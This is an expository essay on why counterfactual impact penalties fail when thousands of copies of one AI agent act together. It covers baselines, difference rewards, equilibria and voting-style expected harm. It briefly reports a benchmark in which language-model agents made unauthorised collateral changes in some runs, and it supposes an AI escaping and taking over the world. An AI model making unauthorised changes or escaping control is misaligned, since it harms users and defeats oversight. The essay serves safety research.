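# Vanishing counterfactual impact when many copies of an AI agent act

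## How a counterfactual impact penalty works, and when it reads zero

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to score well on an objective, usually a numerical reward its designers have written. The designers can rarely list everything they want the agent to leave alone, so they can instead use an impact measure, a single number for how much the agent changes the world. They subtract some multiple of that number, called the impact penalty, from the agent's reward. Most impact measures are counterfactual, meaning they compare the actual world with a baseline, typically the world in which the agent did nothing.

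Researchers designed the counterfactual impact penalty for a single agent. Companies now run thousands of copies, or instances, of the same AI model at once, all with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). When ten thousand copies do the same thing, removing any one of them can leave the world almost unchanged. Each copy's counterfactual impact is then near zero, even if the copies together do great harm. The same problem arises with voters and polluters, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed competing rules for how much of a joint effect to count against one contributor. This section starts with the single-agent penalty because the problem comes from a feature that its inventors wanted.

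### Why penalise impact at all

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered some modest goals for an AI: make paperclips, filter the spam in an account, cure one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue them more or less as intended. A very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer cells by killing the patient. The standard remedy is to add clauses to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), and the more the system can do, the more clauses it needs. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed to limit the size of the effect instead. Their agent maximises

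U = u − μR

where u is the score on the task, R is the penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. They gave u an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach without much trouble, and gave R none. Otherwise the agent might accept an enormous impact in return for an enormous gain on the task.

R compares the world in which the AI turns on with the world in which it never does. To give the second world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagined the start-up signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They described each world by a long list of chosen variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Comparing the worlds atom by atom would be useless, because any action rearranges atoms. In the simplest version, R is the largest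 gap between the probability of any one combination of values for these variables with the AI on and the probability of that same combination with the AI off.

Armstrong and Levinstein compared probabilities rather than outcomes so that only changes predictable in advance would count. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who chooses his candidate partly because he had apricots rather than biscuits, and his vote, one of many, decides the election. The breakfast changed the result, but they did not want it to count as high impact, because many other minor things could also have swung an election that close.

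The weight μ is hard to set. A designer can start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the useful range may be very narrow or may not exist, so one small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously.

### Choosing a baseline

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind split the penalty into two design choices, which are the baseline and the measure of how far the actual state has moved from it. They tested the options in gridworlds, toy environments in which a simulated agent moves one square at a time.

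The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Any irreversible change since then counts as impact, whoever caused it. One of the gridworlds is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent under this baseline takes it off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, even though the agent could reach its own goal in just as few steps without touching the food. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

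The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted or, in Armstrong and Levinstein's version, had never been turned on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for the meal and has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. To avoid the penalty for that deviation, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

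Stepwise inaction removes the incentive by comparing the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent incurs the penalty for each action once, when it acts, and gets nothing back for undoing the result later. Some effects are delayed: a vase placed on a conveyor belt may not break until several steps later. The designer therefore has to simulate what follows the action and what follows doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the two over time.

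Doing nothing is not always a safe default either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. They also thought some offsetting desirable. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase inside. But under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing the door afterward.

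### Measuring the distance from the baseline

The crudest yardstick is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which takes every possible state of the environment into account. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y: 1 if it is already there, less the more steps it needs, 0 if it can never arrive. (This R is separate from Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty.) With s the actual state and s′ the baseline state, the deviation is the average, over all states y, of

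max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

or in words, the average loss of reachability. Gains do not count.

Attainable utility preservation measures impact in terms of goals rather than states. Alexander Turner proposed it in a blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and published a formal version with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in 2020. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals unrelated to the task. For each goal, the method compares the best score the agent could still achieve after the action with the best score it could achieve after doing nothing, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences. Painting some cars pink leaves most other goals about as attainable as before, while filling the universe with pink cars leaves room for little else. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that becomes able to achieve far more of everything has acquired power. In gridworld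 tests by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided interference, offsetting and the hundred-vases problem when combined with stepwise inaction.

All these proposals date from 2015 to 2020, and the core of the theory has changed little since. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still found problems with every baseline and measure they reviewed, and suggested that models might instead learn a notion of impact from human feedback. The side-effects papers cited in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) date from 2017 to 2020. The formula has, however, been applied in new settings. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers such as smaller models.

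Tests of language-model agents that use software tools address the older worry in a different form. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes these tests as concentrating on tool calls that change something. For example, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has 201 office tasks in email, calendars and support tickets. A program compares the changes an agent made with a list of the changes its user had authorised, without using a baseline world. Anything extra counts as collateral damage, such as a comment on an internal ticket when the user asked only for a reply to a customer. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Developers also write the norm down. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public rules for model behaviour,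 says agents should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of October 2026, lists harm minimization among the core values behind those rules.

### Ten thousand copies and one service

Suppose 10,000 copies of one model each send a request to a public service at the same moment. The service fails once 6,000 requests arrive, and the failure does 1,000,000 units of damage. Each copy gains 5 units from its own request. Together the copies gain 50,000 units, a twentieth of the damage.

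The total effect is the harm that the copies do together, 1,000,000. The average effect is that total divided by the 10,000 copies that acted, or 100 per copy. The marginal effect of a copy is the total harm minus the harm there would have been if that copy had not acted and all the others had acted as they did. Without that copy, 9,999 requests still arrive, the service still fails, and the harm is still 1,000,000, so the marginal effect is 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 0. The same is true for every copy, so the 10,000 marginal effects also add up to 0.

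With R measured in units of harm, a copy that sends its request gets U = 5 − μ × 0 = 5, and a copy that holds back gets 0, so every copy sends. Changing μ doesn't help, because the penalty is zero for any μ. A better measure of impact doesn't help either. Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure the distance between the actual state and a baseline state, and here the two states are the same in every respect that matters, because the service is down in both.

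The sushi restaurant example shows why the penalty reads zero. Designers moved to inaction baselines so that an agent wouldn't be penalized for events that would have happened anyway. For one copy among 10,000, those events include everything the other 9,999 do. Going back to the starting-state baseline wouldn't fix this, because it would penalize each copy for the whole failure whether or not that copy had sent a request. Each copy would then have no reason to hold back and a strong reason to block the others' requests.

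Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is ambiguous when an AI has many copies. If one start-up signal launches all 10,000 copies, the world without the signal has no requests, and R counts the entire failure. If each copy has its own independent signal, R is zero for each copy. They wrote mostly about a single AI, though they noted that many low-impact AIs might add up to a large impact. The authorisation test in *Task Success Is Not Enough* would also miss the failure if each copy's user authorised its one request. Every copy would score zero collateral damage, because the benchmark records breaches of permission, not the consequences of permitted acts.

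The marginal effect can also be far too large. Suppose the service failed only if it received all 10,000 requests. Any single copy could then have prevented the failure by not sending its request, so each copy has a marginal effect of 1,000,000. These effects sum to ten billion, which is 10,000 times the actual damage. If each request instead did 100 units of harm regardless of the others, the marginal effects would add up to the actual damage.

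| How the harm arises | Total effect | Average effect | Marginal effect of each copy | Sum of marginal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service fails at 6,000 requests | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Service fails at 10,000 requests | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Each request does 100 units of harm | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The copies behave identically in all three rows and do the same total damage. The rows differ only in the damage curve, which is how total harm depends on the number of copies that act. Real services have curves of many other shapes. Each marginal figure is the correct measure of what one copy changed, given what the rest did, including the 0 in the first row and the 1,000,000 in the second. But neither of those two figures can be a copy's share of the damage, because the shares must add up to 1,000,000.

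### Overdetermination and pre-emption

The first row is a case of overdetermination, meaning there are more contributions than the outcome requires, so no single one is necessary. The service fails at 6,000 requests and receives 10,000, so 4,001 copies would have to hold back to prevent the failure.

Pre-emption also produces zeros, but its structure differs from that of overdetermination. Two people throw stones at a bottle, and either stone would break it. If both stones hit at the same time, the breaking is overdetermined. If one hits a moment earlier and breaks the bottle, it pre-empts the other. The bottle would have broken without the early throw, so the marginal effect of the person who actually broke it is 0. A slow-motion film would show who broke the bottle in this case, but it couldn't distinguish the two throwers' roles if the stones hit together.

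If the requests arrive in a queue, number 6,000 brings the service down, and the last 4,000 reach a service that is already down. Without any one of the first 6,000, number 6,001 would cause the crash instead, after a short delay. Apart from that delay, the marginal effect is again 0 for every copy, including the 4,000 that played no part in the crash. The stepwise baseline gives two different readings for the copy that sent request number 6,000. At the instant of the crash, the service is down with that request and up without it, so the copy is assigned the full 1,000,000. One arrival later, the service is down with or without that request, so the reading is 0.

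If the requests arrived one after another, a server log could be used to separate the first 6,000 copies from the rest. In the running example they all arrive together, so a log can't separate them, and dividing the damage requires a rule for contributors who are alike in every respect.

### A published measure that reads zero

A recent measure for robots and vehicles can read zero in the same way. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score, FeAR, for how much one moving agent narrows another's options. An action is feasible if it leads to no collision. To score agent i's effect on agent j, FeAR compares the range of feasible actions j has, given what everyone is doing, with the range j would have if only i's move were replaced by its expected one, such as carrying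 on at the same speed and in the same direction. The score is the proportion by which i's actual move reduces that range. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's feasible actions scores 0.3.

When two agents press on a third, the score works as long as the pressure is moderate. In one scenario, one agent comes up behind a moving agent and another cuts across in front of it, and they score 0.2 and 0.1. In another, two agents accelerate from either side towards one that is standing still. This leaves the agent in the middle with no feasible action, yet its two attackers score 0 each, less than the agents that only partly restricted the third. The calculation is the same as for the public service. It replaces one attacker's action with its expected move, which is to stay put, but the other attacker still hits the agent in the middle. That agent has no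 feasible action in either the actual case or the comparison case, so the calculated reduction is zero.

George and colleagues acknowledge this caveat. They call the result "seemingly paradoxical", identify it as causal overdetermination, and say that their definition covers only individuals, pointing to separate work on group responsibility. The limitation matters in practice because they also want agents to choose actions by FeAR, for example by picking the one with the lowest average score across everyone nearby. If an agent following this rule correctly predicted that another was about to close in from the far side, it would calculate that closing in as well did no harm to the trapped agent.

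George and colleagues also give each agent a score for its own remaining freedom, and this score does reflect the trap. It compares the agent's feasible range with the range it would have if all the other agents had made their expected moves at once. The agent in the middle scores 0, meaning that the others have left it no room. The calculation changes both attackers' actions together and doesn't show how much of the loss is due to each attacker.

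## The case for charging each copy only for what it changes

The marginal effects in the running example don't add up to the damage, so they can't be shares of it. A defender of the marginal view can accept this but deny that it matters. An agent deciding whether to act needs to know what depends on its decision, and the marginal effect measures that. It can choose well without settling how to divide the damage among the contributors.

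When the service fails only at 10,000 requests, the copies' marginal effects sum to ten billion, while the effect of the whole group is 1,000,000. These figures are consistent because they come from different comparisons. Each copy's marginal effect compares the actual world with one in which only that copy holds back, while the group's effect compares the actual world with one in which no copy sends anything. Counterfactual impact does not imply that a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects.

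Charging shares can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose each copy is charged the average effect, and 9,999 copies will send their requests whatever happens. The last copy would be charged 100 to gain 5, so it holds back. The service fails anyway, and the gain of 5 is lost. Now suppose the gain per request is 200 and 5,999 other copies are sending, so that one more request will bring the service down. The average effect would be 1,000,000/6,000, or about 167. This is less than 200, so the copy sends its request and causes 1,000,000 units of damage for a net reward of about 33. The marginal charge leads to the right decision in both cases, because it is 0 in the first and 1,000,000 in the second.

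### Difference rewards

Computer scientists have built a training method on the same idea. Each agent in a group learns to raise its own reward, while the designer cares about a common objective G. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that the designer usually can't work out the ideal rewards, because doing so would take an accurate model of many learning programs running at once. The designer therefore needs rewards that can be trusted without such a model.

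Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, proposed to pay each agent the difference between G as it is and G with that agent's contribution set to a fixed value such as zero. They called this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. The usual name now is the difference reward. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, write it as

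D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z is what all the agents do and z₋ᵢ is the same without agent i's contribution.

The argument for it takes one line of algebra. Suppose agent i switches from action a to action b and nobody else changes. The second term doesn't depend on what i does, so it cancels:

D_i(b) − D_i(a) = G(b) − G(a)

Any move by the agent that raises its own reward therefore raises the common objective, G, by the same amount. Wolpert and colleagues call such a system "factored". *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that the reward stays factored if the designer subtracts any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own move. This includes subtracting nothing, in which case every agent receives G.

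Rewarding every agent with G gives each one a poor learning signal. An agent among thousands may earn a high reward for a bad action, or a low one for a good action, because of how the others happened to act. Subtracting G(z₋ᵢ) removes much of this noise, and the term is often easy to compute. In a congestion problem, Malialis and colleagues reduce the number of users of the congested resource by one and recalculate the objective. Wolpert and colleagues do not simulate how the other agents would have reacted, whereas the inaction baselines for impact penalties usually require some simulation of what would have followed.

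In the running example, let G be the copies' total gains minus the damage. The difference reward for sending a request is 5 minus the copy's marginal effect on the damage. This equals the penalised score U = u − μR with μ = 1. Scoring an agent with this kind of impact penalty is the same calculation as a difference reward, although the penalty was designed to restrain a single agent and the difference reward to coordinate many.

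The method is still in use. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains AI agents that work on a task together by comparing their joint reward with the reward they would get with one agent removed and the rest unchanged. It presents this as a lighter alternative to Shapley-style credit, which requires evaluating many subsets of the agents.

Wolpert and colleagues also considered a different requirement, that any change which makes every agent better off should improve the common objective, G. Rewards that add up to G always meet this requirement, but they can still lead to a bad outcome. One example is a puzzle about a bar that is only enjoyable when it is neither empty nor crowded. In one version, only one night of the week counts, and with x visitors that night is worth x·e^(−x/6), up to a constant. The value peaks at six visitors. If the visitors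 split it equally, a seventh receives 0.31 for coming, although the total falls from 2.21 to 2.18. An eighth and a ninth also have a reason to come. With difference rewards, the seventh visitor would receive the change in the total, −0.03, and so stays away. In the simulations, equal division did far worse than difference rewards.

Much of the research on designing agents' rewards requires the rewards to sum to the total value the agents produce. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, call this requirement "unwarranted" in the design of multi-agent systems and show that dropping it allows better results.

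### Two stable states

All of this concerns one agent changing its action while the others keep theirs. Wolpert and colleagues say that their definition of "factored" doesn't cover changes by several agents at once. In the running example, the damage occurs when several agents change their actions at once.

If all 10,000 copies start out sending requests, G is −950,000. A copy that stopped would lower both its own reward and G by 5, because the service would still be down. So no copy stops, and each is right to continue given what the others are doing.

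Now suppose that 5,999 copies are sending. The service stays up and G is 29,995, its maximum. One more copy would gain 5 but incur a penalty of 1,000,000, so none joins. None of the 5,999 leaves either, because a copy that left would lose 5 and achieve nothing. The penalty works well here, since any weight μ above 0.000005 would keep the next copy out.

Both states are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own action alone. With difference rewards, the best state is always an equilibrium, because a copy that raised its own reward by leaving it would also raise G, which is already at its highest there. *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* (2014) accordingly treats the designer's task as getting the agents to an equilibrium. But there may be several equilibria, and *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter* (2013)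 acknowledges that the agents may settle on a local optimum instead of the global one.

Moving from the first state to the second requires 4,001 copies to stop together. If they stop one at a time, the first 4,000 each give up 5 units while the service stays down, so G falls by 20,000. When the 4,001st copy stops, the service recovers and G rises by 999,995. A copy charged only for what it changes has no reason to be among the first 4,000.

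Which state the copies end up in depends on where they start. If they begin with no requests and decide one by one, they join until 5,999 are sending and then stop. If they all begin by sending, they all continue. The tipping point is at 6,000. There, each of the 6,000 senders could restore the service by stopping, and wants to. Each of the 4,000 idle copies finds the service already down, so its own request would do no further harm, and it wants to join. If a sender moves first, the service recovers and stays up. If an idle copy moves first, no sender is pivotal any longer and the rest pile in. (These figures assume that each copy knows how many others are acting; uncertainty about this changes the calculation.)

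Wolpert and colleagues concluded that a factored system can't suffer a tragedy of the commons, in which agents pursuing their own rewards leave everyone worse off. That seems too strong, because the rewards here are factored and the copies can still get stuck 950,000 units below what they would have had by doing nothing. Malialis and colleagues describe difference rewards as depending only on the agent's own actions, but with a threshold, the same request earns 5 or −999,995 depending on what thousands of other copies do.

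How bad the worst stable state can be depends on the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied coverage problems, such as drones watching the edge of a wildfire, in which each agent picks something to cover and the group earns the value of everything that at least one agent covers. Under the marginal rule, a drone earns the full value of a stretch it watches alone and nothing for a stretch another drone also watches. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that, among rules whose reward per agent never rises as more agents cover the same thing, only this one always keeps the best state stable. The worst stable state under this rule may achieve only half the value of the best.

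In a simple example with two drones, the first can watch the north side or the south side, each worth 1, and the second can only watch the north or stay idle. If the first watches the north, the second earns nothing by joining it and stays idle. The first would earn 1 on either side, so it has no reason to move. Together they get half the value they would get if the first watched the south and the second watched the north.

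Another rule gives agents some credit for duplicated coverage, which raises the worst case to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. But under this rule, even the best stable arrangement may reach only 63%. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable if agents know only their own options and how many others are covering each option. If the agents also learn, roughly, the highest value still uncovered elsewhere, they can switch between the two rules and get the better guarantee for both the worst case and the best stable arrangement.

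The guarantee of at least half the best total doesn't extend to the public service, because an extra request can eliminate everyone's gains, whereas an extra drone at worst adds nothing. In the running example, the worst stable total is negative, so no positive fraction of the best total is guaranteed.

The marginal rule can also prevent agents from starting something useful. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer) discusses planetary rovers exploring sites, some of which count only if several rovers observe them at the same time. The first rover to arrive at such a site changes nothing, so it gets no reward and never learns that the site was worth visiting. An existing remedy, D++, calculates how much G would rise if n extra copies of the rover were beside it, then divides the increase by n. At a site that needs three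 rovers, a lone rover would be rewarded as if it had two partners, receiving half the site's value.

The first copies to stop sending requests are in the same position as that rover. A designer could likewise give them credit by imagining that other copies stop too. But that credit would depend on what a group could change, which the marginal view was supposed to avoid.

### The indifference patch and the asteroid laser

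In 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein included the general problem in the list of known issues at the end of their paper. They describe the risk that a series of low-impact AIs will have a large impact through their separate decisions, even though no single one does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or the outputs of the others. They write that this is a patch for one issue, and that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections to it, which may be well before it is safe.

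Earlier in the same paper, Armstrong and Levinstein use indifference for the opposite purpose, to get a large impact from AIs that each count as low-impact. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the planet is a very large change. So they divide the job between two AIs, with Alice supplying the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate.

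Alice cares only about the worlds where Bob is off, however unlikely she thinks them. In those worlds, she wants to output the correct x-coordinate and otherwise have little impact. She can do both because the laser misses without a y-coordinate. Bob reasons the same way about worlds where Alice is off. In fact, both are almost certainly on, so the laser receives two correct coordinates and deflects the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this setup still blocks harmful side effects. For instance, if Alice escaped and took over the world, her impact would be high even with Bob off.

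The design fails if the AIs can observe each other. A robot that must act as though the other is off, but can see it moving, has to invent complicated explanations for what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become undefined. Copies that share a public service might have this problem soon, since a slow response is evidence that others are using the service.

Suppose nevertheless that the copies can't detect each other, and that each calculates its impact as Alice does, assuming all the others are off. Each copy finds that the service can handle its one request, so the harm is 0 and the copy keeps its 5 units. All 10,000 copies make the same calculation and send their requests, and the service fails. The requests escape the penalty for the same reason the laser works, which is that neither coordinate does anything alone, and the only difference is that people wanted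 the laser to fire.

The patch does help in some cases. If a single request were enough to bring the service down, the ordinary marginal effect of each of 10,000 senders would still be 0, but a copy that calculated its effect as if it were the only sender would count the full 1,000,000 and not send its request. The same holds for the two stone-throwers and the bottle.

| How the harm arises when 10,000 copies act | Ordinary marginal charge per copy | Charge if each copy supposes the others are off |
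|---|---|---|
| Service fails at 1 request | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Service fails at 6,000 requests | 0 | 0 |
| Service fails at 10,000 requests | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Each request does 100 units of harm | 100 | 100 |

So the patch misses harms that require many copies, though it catches those that one copy could do alone. In the running example, it does worse than the ordinary marginal charge, under which the state with 5,999 senders is stable because the next copy would be charged for the whole failure. Under the patch, that copy assumes the other 5,999 are off, expects its request to do no harm, and sends it. The only stable state left is the one in which all 10,000 copies send and the service fails.

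## The case for counting each copy's chance of making the difference

The marginal charge in the last section assumed that each copy knows how many others are sending requests, but usually a copy could only guess. Its marginal effect is 1,000,000 units of harm if exactly 5,999 others send, and nothing otherwise. Its expected effect is the average of these possible marginal effects, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers have argued since at least 1980 about whether such an expected effect is large enough to give anyone a reason to hold back, mostly using examples about chickens.

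### One chance in T of T units of harm

Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of T, and places a new order each time customers have bought T of them. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farms raise, but one in every T triggers an order for T more. A shopper who has no idea where the count stands has a 1 in T chance of causing T chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is

(1/T) × T = 1 chicken

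The batch size cancels out, so the shopper doesn't need to know it. Shelly Kagan gave this version of the argument in 2011. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, quotes it alongside earlier versions by Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross. Singer compared the certainty of saving ten chickens a year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000, and held that a utilitarian should rank them equally. Norcross imagined an industry that responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year.

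Someone who holds the marginal view can accept this argument, because it adds only uncertainty. Each contributor is still responsible only for what it changes, but its expected effect now equals the average effect, one chicken per chicken bought. If the same were true of the 10,000 copies, each would expect to do 100 units of harm for a gain of 5, and none would send.

### What one copy should expect

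Whether it is true depends on what a copy believes about the other 9,999. Write K for the number of them that send, T for the threshold (6,000) and H for the damage (1,000,000). The expected harm of one more request is

H × P(K = T − 1)

For a damage curve of any shape, with D(k) the total harm when k copies act, the expected harm is the sum over all k of

P(K = k) × [D(k + 1) − D(k)]

Both formulas assume that the other copies' total doesn't depend on this copy's choice, which is doubtful if copies of one model tend to act alike.

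If there are N copies and each of the others sends independently with probability p, then

P(K = T − 1) = C(N − 1, T − 1) × p^(T − 1) × (1 − p)^(N − T)

where C(N − 1, T − 1) is the number of ways to pick which T − 1 of the others send. With p = 0.6, the copy expects about 5,999 others to send, and the chance of exactly that number is about 0.008. The expected harm is about 8,100 units, or 81 times the average effect. With p = 0.7, the copy expects about 6,999 others, give or take 46 (one standard deviation). A total of 5,999 is then almost 22 standard deviations away, and its probability is about 10^−100.

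The chance of being pivotal is highest, at roughly 1/√(2πNp(1 − p)), when the expected total equals the threshold. For a majority vote with p = 0.5, this becomes √(2/(πN)). *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) derives this result, known as the Penrose square-root law. With a hundred times as many voters, each is a tenth as likely to be decisive.

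A copy might instead have no idea how many others will send, and treat every total from 0 to 9,999 as equally likely. Its chance of being pivotal is then 1 in 10,000 and its expected harm is 100, the same as the average effect per copy when all 10,000 act. The two are equal for any damage curve. The expected harm is the average of the N steps D(1) − D(0), D(2) − D(1) and so on up to D(N) − D(N − 1). When the steps are added, the intermediate terms cancel, so the average is (D(N) − D(0))/N, the total damage divided by the number of copies.

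A copy can hold this evenly spread belief and still think the others act independently. It only has to think that they share one value of p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it instead thinks p lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, its chance of making the difference is about 1 in 4,000.

| Belief about the other 9,999 copies | Chance of being pivotal | Expected harm of one request |
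|---|---|---|
| Each sends with probability 0.6 | 0.008 | 8,100 |
| Each sends with probability 0.7 | about 10^−100 | about 10^−94 |
| Each sends with the same unknown probability, between 0.5 and 0.9 | 1 in 4,000 | 250 |
| Every total is equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| All are certain to send | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same average value of p and differ only in how sure the copy is of p's value. That difference raises the expected harm from practically nothing to 250.

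Since a request gains 5 units, a copy should hold back when its chance of being pivotal is above 1 in 200,000. For independent copies that know p, this is true only when p is between about 0.58 and 0.62. Above that range, the service is nearly certain to fail, so each copy sends its request because doing so no longer affects the outcome. Roughly the same two stable states therefore remain as in the last section. Copies that start with p below 0.62 drift towards 0.58, where sending and holding back are equally good. At that point they gain about 29,000 units in total, close to the maximum of 29,995, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 16,000. Copies that start above 0.62 drift towards all sending.

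Expected effects, like marginal effects, can't be treated as shares of the damage, because they don't add up to it. At p = 0.6, about 6,000 copies each have an expected effect of about 8,100 units. These total about 49 million units, while the expected damage is about 500,000.

### What elections show

An election is the same problem with the threshold at half the votes, and researchers have compared the formulas with real election data. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined an election in which the better candidate is worth $33 billion to the public and 122,293,322 people vote, each with an independent 50.5% chance of supporting her. One more vote for her has an expected value of $4.77 × 10^−2650. But Barnett (2020) observes in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that changing 50.5% to 50% raises that value to over a million dollars.

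Brennan's model is too sensitive to be a good guide to elections. It implies near certainty that a candidate polling at 50.5% will finish between 50.4% and 50.6%, a precision that polls don't have. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) gives a counterexample from the Australian state of Victoria, where 2,461,708 people voted in 1985 and control of the upper house came down to a single vote. Under Brennan's model, such a result should not happen in the lifetime of the universe.

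Barnett replaced the model with two weaker assumptions. The first is that an exact tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the favourite gets less than half the vote. The second is that if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that the margin is within ten percentage points. The favourite lost 12 US Senate races between 2010 and 2018, 11 of them by no more than ten points.

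In an election with a million other voters and an underdog with a 10% chance of winning, there is at least a 5% chance that the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible counts, and a tie is at least as likely as any of the others, so the probability of a tie is at least 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. In general, if there are N other voters and the underdog's chance of winning is u, the chance of a decisive vote is at least 10u/N.

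Forecasts give the same order of magnitude. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls from a week before the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be needed for victory by the chance that the state would be tied in that case. They estimated that the average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and that voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance.

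Ord reached a slightly lower bound than Barnett's by assuming only that the belief about the vote share has one peak. His method also works for thresholds other than half, including the public service's. Suppose a copy thinks the service will probably fail, and its belief about K has one peak, above 5,999. Then among the 6,000 totals from 0 to 5,999, 5,999 is at least as likely as any other. If u is the chance that the service would stay up without this copy's request, the chance of being pivotal is at least u/6,000. So the expected harm exceeds the gain of 5 units whenever u is above 3%, and the copy can conclude this without a model of how the others decide.

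Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, object that real beliefs about an election's outcome may have two peaks. In one example, a candidate is polling at 52%, but 4% of the electorate votes as a guru directs, and the guru may change his mind. The candidate will probably get about 52% or about 48%, and a tie is less likely than either. A late terrorist attack, or a group that pollsters fail to reach, could also make a tie less likely than a result on either side of it. Liron and Enoch agree with Barnett that people have concluded too quickly that a vote almost never has enough expected value to be worth casting. But they think it unclear how many real elections his argument covers, and they don't estimate how often beliefs have two peaks. Their objection would matter a great deal for copies that all follow a common source.

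### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson argues that the 1 in T reasoning is invalid even when the threshold is clear and the belief has one peak. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Sale number 18,001 would trigger 5,000 extra shirts, so by Kagan's reasoning each purchase should have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that sale.

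A customer who knows Richard's history should put the chance far lower. Even if sales followed a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt would be about 1 in 80 billion, so the expected effect of buying one is practically zero shirts. Like the copy that puts p at 0.7, this customer is sure that the total will fall far to one side of the threshold.

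Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Shops send out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and every link between the shopper and the farm has some slack of this kind. In his view, the reliability of these buffers matters more than their size. He adds that even if a purchase did move the price of cattle by a cent, herd sizes would hardly change, because ranchers tend to raise as many animals as they can afford. He also gives the example of a power grid, where one household turning off its lights shifts the local voltage by an amount that no power station can measure.

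He concludes that the expected effect equals the average effect only for someone who knows nothing but the average. People generally know more, and what they know often indicates that they are far from any threshold.

### Chickens by the million

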